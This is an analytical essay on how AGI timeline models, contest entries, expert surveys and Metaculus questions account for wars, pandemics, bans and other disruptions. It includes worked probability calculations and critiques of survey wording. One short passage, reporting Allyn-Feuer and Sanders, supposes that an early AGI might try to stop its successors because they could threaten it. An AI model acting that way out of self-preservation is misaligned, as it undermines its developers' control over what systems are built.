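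The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* takes the number of workers as an outside input, so a pandemic could enter the model there. A later pandemic would matter less because AI would be doing more of the tasks. If 10% of researchers stopped work before AI had taken over any tasks, research input would fall by 10%, but if AI had already taken over half of them, research input would fall by about 5%.

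A ban on larger training runs would cap the physical compute part of effective compute, but software could still improve. If r is above 1, the software loop could keep accelerating under the ban. In the model, a government would have to restrict research as well as hardware to stop progress.

Shocks are harder to represent in *GATE* because its planner has foresight and would stockpile chips if a war were coming. To represent a surprise, a user would have to run the model up to the outbreak of war, remove some of the chips and solve it again from there. The adjustment costs would then be useful, since they would make it expensive to rebuild quickly.

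### A worked illustration

These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that AGI needs six more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, which is close to the real growth rate from 2020 to 2025. AGI then arrives in year 6.

Suppose a war begins in year 2 and cuts growth to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year for three years. By year 5, effective compute has grown by 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 orders of magnitude. The remaining 3.25 take another 3.25 years at the old rate, so AGI arrives in year 8.25.

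| Case | Growth from year 2, in orders of magnitude a year | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 1 | Year 6 |
| War | 0.25 for three years, then 1 | Year 8.25 |
| Mobilization | 1.5 until AGI | About year 4.7 |
| Disruption, then mobilization | 0.25 for one year, 1.5 for two years, then 1 | Year 5.75 |

In the last case the war brings AGI forward by three months, even though it begins with a year of severe disruption. As long as both phases end before AGI arrives, the change in the date is

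delay = 0.75 × years of disruption − 0.5 × years of mobilization.

Each year of disruption therefore takes a year and a half of mobilization to make up, and there may not be enough time before AGI arrives. If the three-year disruption led to a mobilization that lasted until AGI, AGI would still arrive in about year 7.2. For a war that starts in year 2, any disruption longer than about 19 months causes a net delay, however long the mobilization continues. For a war that starts in year 5, the limit is about five months.

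The mobilization rate is probably the more generous of the two. Effective compute would grow about thirtyfold a year instead of tenfold, and Davidson's point about chip supply suggests that money alone could not sustain this for long. The disruption rate is less extreme than it looks, because its three-quarters cut in growth, from 1 to 0.25, is close to the cut of about two-thirds that Davidson's model gives when all new chips stop after the share of chips has reached its ceiling.

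The example also leaves out the feedback loop, which changes how long a delay a loss of computing power causes. Suppose that a war destroyed enough chips to set effective compute back by one order of magnitude. In the example, this causes a one-year delay whenever it happens. In Davidson's model, the delay would be about two years early in the transition, when effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. A year before AGI, his median simulations have hardware doubling about every four months and software about every two and a half months. If the chip factories survived and research continued at that pace, effective compute would recover in about five months.

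## How does the most detailed list of derailments work, and what does it leave out?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include wars, bans and pandemics in their calculation, while Cotra's and Davidson's models leave readers to add them by hand. They wrote their 2023 paper for an Open Philanthropy contest on the likelihood of AGI by the start of 2043, which they put at 0.4%. Five of the ten probabilities behind that figure concern events that could derail AI progress, such as a war or a depression. No other major timeline report gives separate probabilities for so many such events. All five can only lower the estimate, and the paper includes no probability for an event that would bring AGI forward.

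### Ten steps and their product

The contest required AGI to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean $25 an hour, including robot bodies and a share of the training costs. They listed ten steps that must all succeed and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. They later repeated the exercise for 2100.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
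|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
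| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

For 2043, the arithmetic is:

technical steps: 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.0106

derailments: 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.377

all ten: 0.0106 × 0.377 = 0.0040.

Without the derailments, the estimate would be 1.06%, so they cut it by a factor of about 2.7. The technical steps cut it by a factor of 94, so readers who dismiss the paper because they think a war is unlikely are disputing the smaller reduction.

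Most of the pessimism comes from three technical arguments. First, AI in 2023 still could not drive reliably or replace radiologists, and researchers could not even simulate a worm with 302 neurons, which suggested that the algorithms were missing something basic. Second, people take 20 to 30 years to learn a skilled job, largely through real-world practice, and a faster computer does not help an AI chef that has to bake a hundred soufflés one after another. Third, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the human brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. An AI that needed that much computation would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware.

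### Where the derailment numbers come from

For war and depression, the paper gives both the chance of the event and the chance that it would push AGI past the deadline. It gives less support for its treatment of the other derailments.

| Derailment | Chance of the event | Chance that it pushes AGI past the date | Chance of avoiding derailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | not given | not given | 70% |
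| AI-caused delay | not given | not given | 90% |
| War | 40% | 75% | 70% |
| Natural pandemic | about 18% | not given | 95% |
| Engineered pandemic | about 3% | not given | 95% |
| Depression | 10% | 50% | 95% |

**Regulation.** Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect governments to act once computers can think and talk and their costs are falling fast, because people will fear for their jobs and states will fear for their security. They point to technologies that societies have held back, such as nuclear power since the 1970s and human cloning since the 1990s. They still think the economic benefits will probably outweigh these fears, and they call their 70% figure a guess. Regulation lowers the final estimate as much as war does, but far less evidence supports the figure for regulation.

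Another guess is that AI itself could cause a delay. An early AGI that was intelligent but expensive might warn people that going further was dangerous. It might also try to stop its successors because they could threaten it too.

The war estimate relies on other people's forecasts. In 2021, six superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) gave a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. If the risk stays constant, the chance over 15 years is 1 − 0.86³, or 36%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also extrapolated 71% from polls of international relations experts, but they treated the share of respondents who predicted a conflict as the probability that one would happen. For a global war, they cite forecasts of 20% to 45%.

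They leaned towards lower numbers, perhaps 30% for a war over Taiwan and 10% for a global war, and then raised the total to 40% because progress towards AGI would make war more likely. This adjustment, which they call substantial, is at most ten percentage points. It is only three points if the two wars are independent, because the chance of at least one would then already be 37%.

The 75% chance that a war would derail AGI depends heavily on timing. An invasion of Taiwan would cut off most advanced AI chips for years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if AGI arrived before 2043, it would probably do so in the last five years, so even a short delay could push it past the deadline. The other 25% covers limited wars and wars that begin too late to matter. The chance of avoiding derailment by war is then 1 − 0.40 × 0.75, or 70%.

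In the 2100 column, the chance of derailment by war falls from 30% to 10%, even though the later deadline leaves more time for wars. If severe wars kept happening at the rate implied by a 40% chance in 20 years, there would be an 86% chance of at least one by 2100. Combined with the 10% chance of derailment, this implies that only about one in nine futures with such a war would miss the later date, while the rest would have time to recover.

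**Pandemics.** Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume a 1% yearly risk of a natural pandemic as bad as the Spanish flu, or 18% over 20 years (1 − 0.99²⁰). They put the chance of derailment at 5%, which implies that a little over a quarter of such pandemics would push AGI past the date. In the rest, vaccines might arrive quickly, AI might help design treatments, or the delay might be too short to matter.

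Engineered pandemics also get a 5% chance of derailment, higher than the 3% their summary gives for the pandemic itself, apparently because AI could make such weapons easier to build. Their sources imply a risk of roughly 2% to 6%. They considered lowering it because AGI might come first, and raising it because AI could help attackers. The chance that neither kind of pandemic causes a derailment is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

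**Depression.** They count one depression in about 200 years of American history that slowed technology, so they put the chance of another at about 10% in 20 years. People invented plenty in the 1930s, but American patent applications fell by over 40% and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. They assume that half of depressions would make AGI miss the deadline, which gives a 5% chance of derailment.

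The categories overlap a little. Under regulation, the paper also discusses rival countries that refuse to let a leader in AI proceed, and it later lists the same rivalry as a cause of war. An attack on an AI company could count under either heading.

### The effects of war

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe many ways in which a war could delay AGI:

- Fighting destroys data centres, power plants or chip factories.
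- It destroys the few sites that make essential equipment, such as the machines that print circuits onto chips.
- Shipping and trade stop, and factories run out of materials.
- Demand for chips collapses, and investment in making them falls too.
- Armies draft engineers, and the next generation misses part of its education.
- AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area and London die, flee or join the war effort.
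- Governments take chips and computing power away from AGI research.
- Investors lose confidence, perhaps from the mere threat of war.
- A rival attacks whoever is building AGI, with conventional or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or economic pressure.

They also list thirteen ways a conflict over Taiwan could reduce the supply of chips to AI developers, including sabotage by TSMC employees and a shortage of neon gas. TSMC's chair, Mark Liu, had said that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers.

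The paper describes no war that speeds AI up, but some of the delays it lists could do so. Taking computing power for the war effort slows AGI only if the war effort does not include advanced AI. In one of the thirteen Taiwan scenarios, TSMC's factories keep running but sell to China, which would hurt Western developers and help Chinese ones. The contest was not about which country would build AGI.

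The reasons the paper gives for states to fight are also reasons for them to race to build AGI. Russia's leaders might attack if they thought American AGI would wipe out their exports and military power, but they could also spend enormous sums building their own, and the United States would have a strong reason to finish first. The paper gives no probability that states would race.

The paper treats pandemics similarly, although it contains two examples of a pandemic speeding things up. In one, companies had about as good a case for remote work in 2019 as in 2023, but it took a pandemic to make them reconsider how they worked. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use this example to show how slowly companies adopt even useful technology. By the same reasoning, another pandemic might push companies to adopt AI sooner, which would matter here because the paper's milestone requires AI to be in use at scale.

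In the other example, carmakers cancelled chip orders when sales collapsed in 2020 and then could not get enough chips when demand returned. The American government responded to the shortage with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories. The paper uses the episode to show that chip supply takes years to expand. The pandemic also led to public money for the industry that AGI depends on, with two decades left before the deadline.

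### How the paper handles acceleration

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss whether AI could speed up its own development, but mainly in prose, and they give it no step of its own. Their main argument is historical. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, yet British growth per person never exceeded 1% a year in the 1700s. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, and this never caused a sudden jump in the number of transistors on a chip. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expect early AGI to be expensive and unreliable, and think companies would need years to learn how to use it.

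They also argue that research is limited by how much anyone is willing to spend, not by a shortage of clever people. Millions of clever people already exist, and only a tiny fraction of them work on AGI or chips, so more human-level minds at human cost would not necessarily change much.

If they are right that spending is the main limit on research, mobilization matters more to the forecast, because a frightened government can quickly become willing to spend more. Money can't speed up everything, and they give good reasons why chip factories take years to build. Still, it is odd that they leave out the events most likely to raise spending.

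Some acceleration does enter the numbers, mostly through the 46% for chips and power. To get this figure, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split the possible requirements into seven equally likely bands:

| Wafers needed | Large power plants needed | Chance of producing both |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 1 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 3% |
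| 1 billion | 10,000 | under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 10,000 | under 1% |

A wafer is a disc of silicon that yields about 50 large AI chips, and a large power plant here means one that supplies a gigawatt. The average is 46%. They give a 5% chance that wafer production alone could meet the billion-wafer requirement, which would take growth of 85% a year for 15 years. They say that such allowances include some help from AI. The robot step also assumes that AGI would speed up robotics.

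A state crash programme could be part of the same allowance, since it would be one way to build factories that fast. Readers can't tell how much of the 46% depends on such a programme. They also can't increase that share for futures where a war has started, because the war step comes later and can only lower the overall estimate.

### Objections to multiplying the steps

When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders posted the paper on an online forum, a commenter objected that the calculation requires too many things to go right. Excellent algorithms could make up for scarce chips, or plentiful chips for wasteful algorithms. The commenter compared the method to saying that the sum of five random numbers has a 1 in 32 chance of being above its average, because each number has an even chance of being above its own average. The correct answer is 1 in 2, because a high number can offset a low one.

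One of the authors replied that the probabilities are conditional, so each step's probability already accounts for the success of earlier steps, and that the paper averages over a wide range of computing requirements. This is a fair answer for chip production, where the odds are 98% if AGI needs few chips. It works less well for the algorithms and the speed of learning, because those steps either succeed or fail, and success elsewhere can't make up for a failure.

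The commenter also found it unclear what each number is conditional on. The fifth step requires the world to produce enough chips for AGI. If that step has succeeded, then presumably no early war destroyed the chip factories. Counting such a war again in the eighth step would lower the estimate twice for the same event.

The arithmetic is consistent if the technical probabilities assume no disruption and the derailments are then subtracted. The author defended forecasting the factors separately because it is easier than mixing them into a few broad estimates. In a footnote, the author also concedes that some steps might make more sense in a different order, such as estimating chip production after assuming that no derailment occurs. If the probabilities are read this way, the 46% is a conditional forecast, and quoting it alone as the chance that chip production will grow enough would be misleading.

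The commenter asked whether the authors thought a war over Taiwan would make AGI impossible by 2043. One author said no, and that the 70% is the chance that war does not delay AGI past 2043. The commenter concluded that the figure was just an adjustment for something that lengthens timelines, and suggested also listing the things that shorten them. The commenter did think that disruptions usually slow technology down, but also that they tend to raise very small probabilities by adding uncertainty.

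### The missing term for war

A little algebra shows why a war could raise a very small probability. Let

- *p* be the chance of AGI by the date if there is no war,
- *d* be the chance that a war derails AGI in a future where it would otherwise have arrived in time,
- *m* be the chance that a war effort produces AGI in time in a future where it would otherwise have been late.

Then

P(AGI by the date, given war) = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*m*.

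Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in effect set *m* to zero. War makes no difference to the forecast when its gains and losses cancel, which happens when

*m* = *dp* / (1 − *p*).

Their figure for *d* is 75%. Dividing their final estimate by the 70% for war gives *p* = 0.57%. This makes the break-even value of *m* tiny, but it rises steeply with a forecaster's confidence that AGI will arrive in time.

| Chance of AGI without war (*p*) | Value of *m* at which war is neutral |
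|---|---|
| 0.57% | 0.43% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% |

At *p* = 0.57%, AGI fails to arrive in almost every future, which leaves few successes for war to ruin and many failures that a war effort could rescue. If *m* were just 1%, the chance of AGI given war would be about 1.1%, twice the chance without war. With a 40% chance of war, the overall estimate would rise from 0.4% to 0.8%. At *p* = 50%, a war effort would have to rescue failures as often as war ruins successes to offset the damage. Above about 57%, it could not offset the damage even if it rescued every failure.

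This does not show how large *m* is, and it could be well below 0.43%. In most of the paper's failure scenarios, several steps go wrong, and a war effort would have to fix all of them before 2043. If the technical steps are independent, there is about a 5% chance that exactly one of them fails and that regulation, AI-caused delay, pandemics and depression do not derail progress. If war rescued about one in twelve of these cases, its overall effect would be neutral.

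More than half of the near misses fail because AGI costs too much to run. A war over Taiwan would probably make that worse by raising chip prices. A war effort has a better chance if the missing piece is an algorithm, or if the war leaves the chip factories standing. *m* therefore depends on the type of war, and needs separate estimates for an invasion of Taiwan and for a long rivalry with little fighting.

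The same formula makes war look much worse to people who expect AGI soon. But they should not copy the 75% unchanged, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose it for a world in which AGI would barely meet the deadline. If AGI would otherwise arrive ten years before the deadline, a war that delays it by five years would not make it late.

### Another entry in the same contest

Another contestant estimated a probability of about 14% for AGI by 2043. The calculation starts from 24.8%, a weighted average of four earlier forecasts, and adjusts it with 28 scenarios. Each scenario has a probability, a weight and a positive or negative sign, and 18 of the 28 are positive.

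Most of the positive entries are abilities that AI might acquire, such as cutting hair or repairing cars, so the list is less balanced than it looks. The main negative entries come from the wider economy. Continued outsourcing to countries with cheap labour gets a probability of 88% and the largest weight of any entry, because employers who can hire cheaply have less reason to automate. Severe recession or long stagnation gets 36%, and taxes or restrictions on AI products get 60%.

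One positive entry resembles an accelerant. The contestant gives a 30% chance that AI puts many people out of work and that companies invest the extra profits in more AI. The same upheaval appears on the negative side, where governments respond with expensive welfare programmes that crowd out private investment. The contestant gives this delay only a modest weight, partly because technology sometimes advances faster in bad times, but does not list that possibility as a separate positive entry.

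War and pandemics are not among the 28 scenarios. The entry mentions war only in passing, as a more likely catastrophe by 2043 than one caused by AI. The contestant could count scenarios as either delaying or accelerating AGI, but still did not consider what a war would do. The weights are subjective, which makes them hard to compare with the probabilities of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who at least say what each event would have to do to count.

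### Inference costs since 2023

The lowest probability in the paper is the 16% for inference cost, the cost of running an AI after training. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this cost had to fall about 100,000-fold. They expected hardware to provide a factor of 10 to 100 and the rest to come from AGI needing far less computation than a brain. In the forum discussion, one of them said lowering their estimate of the brain's computation by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. That change alone would raise the final estimate to between 0.65% and 0.9%.

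The price of a given level of AI performance has since fallen much faster than it would have from better hardware alone, because algorithms have improved too. If the price fell tenfold a year, a 100,000-fold fall would take five years.

The paper's 16% concerns the price of an hour of AI labour that covers nearly every job, including the physical ones, and nobody sells that yet. Today's prices are for things AI can already do, but their trend still makes 16% look much too low. If this step were certain and the other nine probabilities stayed the same, the final estimate would be 2.5%.

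Raising the technical odds also increases the number of percentage points that the derailments subtract. They took only about two-thirds of a percentage point off the original estimate, but if all five technical steps were certain, they would lower it from 100% to 38%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn against using their numbers that way. They advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment probabilities substantially, because there is less time for a derailment to happen and more time to recover before 2043.

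If the risk is constant, a 40% chance of severe war over 20 years is about 2.5% a year, or about 7% over three years. The betting odds in the Taiwan essay implied a much higher risk over the next few years, so a constant rate may be a poor guide for forecasts of AGI within a few years.

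## What do expert surveys and forecasting questions assume about disruption?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated how likely wars, pandemics and depressions were to derail AGI. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, excludes such events. Before asking when machines will outperform people at every task, it tells respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." The main AGI questions on the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold have no such instruction, so forecasters there should account for a war or a ban, whether it would delay AGI or speed it up.

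### Where the clause came from

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used an early version of this assumption in 2011, when they asked 35 people at a conference for dates "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress." Müller and Bostrom introduced the present wording in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It rules out more than the 2011 version. A depression that halved research budgets would be a major disruption of science, but few people would call it a global catastrophe that halted progress.

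Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people and got 170 responses. They approached participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and two conferences on AGI, a Greek professional association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Their two later questions, about superintelligence and its effects, assumed that such machines would exist at some point, so they didn't need the clause about disruption.

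AI Impacts modelled its question on this one, according to its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), but set a harder milestone, in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' question included the clause in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The group's fourth survey, in 2024, presumably included it too, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the questions as almost entirely identical every year. As of October 2025, the group had not published the 2024 results.

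| Survey question | Respondents told to assume | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, 2011 | No global catastrophe halts progress | 2050 |
| Most professions, 2012–13 | No major negative disruption of science | 2040 |
| Every task, 2016 | The same | 2061 |
| Every task, 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| Every task, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 2016 | Nothing about disruption | 2136 |
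| Every occupation, 2022 | Nothing about disruption | 2164 |
| Every occupation, 2023 | Nothing about disruption | 2116 |

### How the 2023 survey worked

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues and found about 18,500 working email addresses. It offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to reply.

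Grace and colleagues randomly assigned 1,714 respondents to the question about every task and another 774 to the one about every occupation. Half of each group gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve for every task reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 2047 date, often called the median, is the median of this average curve, which can differ from the middle respondent's date for a 50% chance.

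The people asked about every occupation first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and then estimated when machines could do all occupations. Nobody told them to assume that science would continue undisrupted, so the 2116 forecast, at least in its wording, is not conditional on that assumption as the 2047 forecast is. The survey's questions about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, also omit the assumption.

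Grace and colleagues mention the clause as one difference that might help explain the 69-year gap. Respondents who allow for wars should give later dates, but this can't explain much of the gap. In the 2016 survey, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the chance that AI could do every task within 20 years at 10%, and the chance that it could do every occupation at 0.01%. Disruption alone could account for that difference only if respondents thought there was a 99.9% chance of a disruption that ruled out such AI. The list of occupations that came first, or the word "occupation" itself, must have had a much larger effect.

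The instruction to judge feasibility and ignore adoption also limits which delays can count. A law against AI surgeons would not affect the date for surgeons, but a ban on AI research could, because it would delay when AI surgeons become feasible. For the narrower tasks, respondents even had to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to build the system.

### What the clause leaves in

The clause rules out only negative disruption, so the forecasts exclude setbacks to research but can include events that would speed it up. Respondents who expected a government crash programme or a surge in funding were free to count it, and they were not told to assume that research would continue at its usual pace.

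Suppose a respondent sees a 10% chance of a crash programme. They put the chance of AGI by some date at 68% with a crash programme and 48% without one. Their answer to the survey should be 0.1 × 68% + 0.9 × 48%, or 50%. That answer already includes two percentage points for the possibility of a crash programme, so a reader who adjusted it upwards for crash programmes would count them twice.

Probably few respondents did anything like this. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and most of the rest may have had ordinary technical progress in mind. In that case, their forecasts leave out both kinds of surprise, though the survey asked them to leave out only one.

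The survey's questions about the causes of AI progress are lopsided in the same way. In the full questionnaire, included in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents estimate how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with half as much funding, research effort, work on training data or progress in algorithms, or with a smaller fall in hardware prices. Each version of the question covers one of these changes, and none has respondents imagine twice as much of anything.

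Between 59 and 71 people answered each version of the question in 2016. The median respondent thought that halving funding would have reduced progress by 40%, and that halving the number of researchers would have reduced it by 30%. These are among the few estimates from a large survey of how much a factor matters, and they give a rough idea of the effect of a surge. If halving funding leaves 60% of the progress, and the same ratio applies to increases, doubling funding would have produced 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, times as much progress. The respondents might have given a lower figure, because extra money can be hard to use well.

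A clause of this kind has a sensible rationale, since Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI. A machine learning researcher has no special insight into the chance of an invasion of Taiwan, so it is reasonable to ask them only about the science and get the odds of a war from somebody else. But they have no special insight into state crash programmes either, so the argument supports excluding these programmes as well as wars.

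It is also hard to tell what respondents thought the clause excluded. The 2022 and 2023 surveys came soon after a pandemic that had closed universities while AI research kept growing, and respondents might disagree about whether that was a major disruption of science. They might also disagree about whether a ban on large training runs is a disruption or just a policy. War is even harder to classify, because it might kill researchers and destroy chip factories, or it might lead governments to spend heavily on AI while laboratories kept working. Read literally, the clause allows the second kind of war, since scientific activity continues, but many respondents probably excluded all wars.

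### Removing the condition

In an invented example, the chance of AGI by some year is 50% without a disruption, a disruption has a 20% chance, and if it happens the chance of AGI falls to 20%. The unconditional chance is then

P(AGI by that year) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44.

There is a shorter way to write this. Let *c* be the conditional forecast, *d* the chance of a disruption, and *k* the proportion by which a disruption reduces the chance of AGI. The unconditional forecast is

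*c* × (1 − *dk*).

In the example, a disruption cuts the chance from 50% to 20%, so *k* is 60% and the forecast is again 50% × (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) = 44%. If a disruption made AGI more likely, *k* would be negative and the forecast would rise. Whatever *k* is, a 20% chance of disruption can only move a 50% forecast to between 40% and 60%.

A 12% reduction could also move the 2047 date to around 2050. The unconditional chance would then reach 50% when the conditional curve reaches 50 ÷ 0.88, or about 57%. The survey's curve rises by an average of two points a year between 2027 and 2047, and at that rate the extra seven points would take about three and a half years. The date would move further if the curve flattened out after 2047.

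The wording of one question shifted the survey's 50% date for every task several times as much as a 20% chance of a serious disruption would. Respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put that date 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

The condition matters more for later dates because there is more time for a disruption to occur. The next table applies the formula to Müller and Bostrom's medians, with an invented 1% chance of disruption each year from 2012 and the same 60% reduction.

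| Year | Chance of AI, assuming no disruption | Chance of a disruption by then | Chance of AI without the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 2040 | 50% | 25% | 43% |
| 2075 | 90% | 47% | 65% |

The last row is too pessimistic, since a disruption in the 2020s would leave half a century to recover. But even if a disruption reduced the chance by only 20%, the 90% forecast would fall to about 82%. Ignoring disruption therefore matters much more when quoting 2075 as a near-certainty than when quoting 2040 as an even chance.

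### Dates quoted without the condition

Grace and colleagues include the condition in their abstract, where the 2047 forecast begins "If science continues undisrupted". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports the 2016 survey, omits the condition. Its abstract and main text both state without it that researchers gave even odds to AI surpassing people at every task within 45 years.

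People who cite the surveys usually also leave out the condition about disruption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives 2047 in its summary without mentioning disruption. It also says the 2116 date requires economic deployment, although AI Impacts asked only about feasibility. The report recommends that forecasters ask more conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. The 2047 date is already the answer to a conditional question, but policymakers can use it that way only if they know the condition.

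Omitting the surveys' no-disruption condition does little harm when the point is the trend. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) cites the AI Impacts surveys to show that researchers' timelines have become shorter, and the comparison is fair because the condition stayed the same from 2016 to 2023. But the same passage places the survey dates beside the Metaculus median, which fell from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. These dates are not directly comparable, because only the Metaculus forecast allows for disruption. If the survey forecast also allowed for it, the survey date would probably be later and the gap wider.

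The survey's date of 2047 now looks too late, and its respondents seem to have misjudged what AI would find difficult. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem, but Todd noted in 2026 that AI had already solved important open problems in mathematics. The median date in a 2025 forecasting survey, summarised in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, was 2030, though for the easier milestone of AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Removing the condition about disruption would push the 2047 date even later and make its apparent error larger.

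### What Metaculus and Manifold count

Metaculus' best-known AGI question is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Forecasters predict when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce a single system that passes a set of tests. In one test, judges try to expose the system as a machine during a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio. In August 2025 the median of 1,741 forecasters was July 2032, and the middle half of the distribution ran from November 2027 to December 2041. Manifold's play-money market of the same name uses the same question and criteria. Its 23 traders gave an expected date in 2036, which is an average and so more sensitive than a median to very late dates.

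The question's criteria describe what the system must do and don't tell forecasters what to assume about the state of the world. If a war stopped AI research for ten years, the question would stay open and the answer would be a later date. A temporary ban would have the same effect. If a crash programme succeeded early, the question would resolve early. Delays and accelerations therefore count equally, which makes the question a better source than the surveys for anyone who wants an unconditional date.

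But a secret programme can speed up AGI and still count as a delay. If a government built a system that could pass every test and kept it classified, AGI would exist, but the question would remain open until someone announced it. A state that took over the leading AI companies during a war might speed up the technology and delay the announcement. The Metaculus date is a forecast of when AGI becomes public, which could differ from when it is first built, particularly if governments are heavily involved.

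The forecast can account for a permanent halt only through the option for dates after 2199, which had 1.4% of the probability in August 2025. That 1.4% has to cover human extinction, a lasting worldwide ban, the collapse of industrial civilisation and the possibility that AGI is just extremely difficult. Forecasters have little reason to estimate these risks carefully, because Metaculus scores people on their accuracy and could not award points after a catastrophe of that size. In practice, they probably assume that civilisation survives.

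The published numbers do not show how forecasters accounted for smaller disruptions. The upper quartile is more than nine years after the median, while the lower quartile is less than five years before it. The longer tail might reflect fear of a war over Taiwan or doubts about the technology. Some Metaculus users evidently do consider war. On the page for a question about a less demanding system, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), the factor with the most votes by October 2025 was a Chinese war with Taiwan, labelled as making the date earlier. The second most popular factor was a joke about an AI attending art school in Vienna, so the votes are weak evidence of what careful forecasters believe.

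Forecasters can also use a conditional survey result to answer an unconditional question. Metaculus's background text for the less demanding system cites a study in which half of AI researchers gave a 50% chance by 2040. The figure matches Müller and Bostrom's, but the text doesn't mention their assumption about disruption. A forecaster who started from 2040 and adjusted it for recent progress would have unintentionally left out the possibility of war.

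Disruption can also be part of the question itself. Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024) also requires that no major global conflict occurs before then, and its 99 forecasters put the chance of reaching 2050 with neither at 5%. Combined with an estimate of the chance of conflict, this gives a forecast much like the ones in the surveys:

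P(AGI by 2050, given no conflict) = 1 − 0.05 ÷ P(no conflict by 2050).

If the chance of avoiding a major conflict is 70%, the chance of AGI by 2050 without one is about 93%. If the chance of avoiding one is 50%, the chance of AGI without one is 90%. This forecast barely depends on how likely a conflict is, so people who disagree about the risk of war could still agree on it. To get an overall probability of AGI by 2050, they would also need the chance of AGI by then if a major conflict does occur, which neither the question nor any of the AI Impacts surveys covers.

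## Which factors do forecasting tournaments and teams cite in each direction?

A Metaculus median gives a date without reasons. Some tournaments and forecasting teams also publish rationales, in which forecasters explain their numbers, so readers can check whether anyone considered a war and which way they expected it to move the date. In the rationales from a large 2022 tournament, forecasters named five kinds of event that could delay advanced AI. War was one of the five, and it was also the only kind of event they named that could bring advanced AI forward.

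### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

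Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts and arguments with teammates. Each team then wrote a rationale summarising the main arguments behind its members' forecasts, and the institute gave prizes for good rationales. Nobody can check a forecast about 2060 for decades, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

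Two questions concerned AGI. One asked when a single "advanced AI" system would pass four tests similar to those in the main Metaculus question. The other asked how likely it was that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI existed by a given year. Hadshar gives the medians in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

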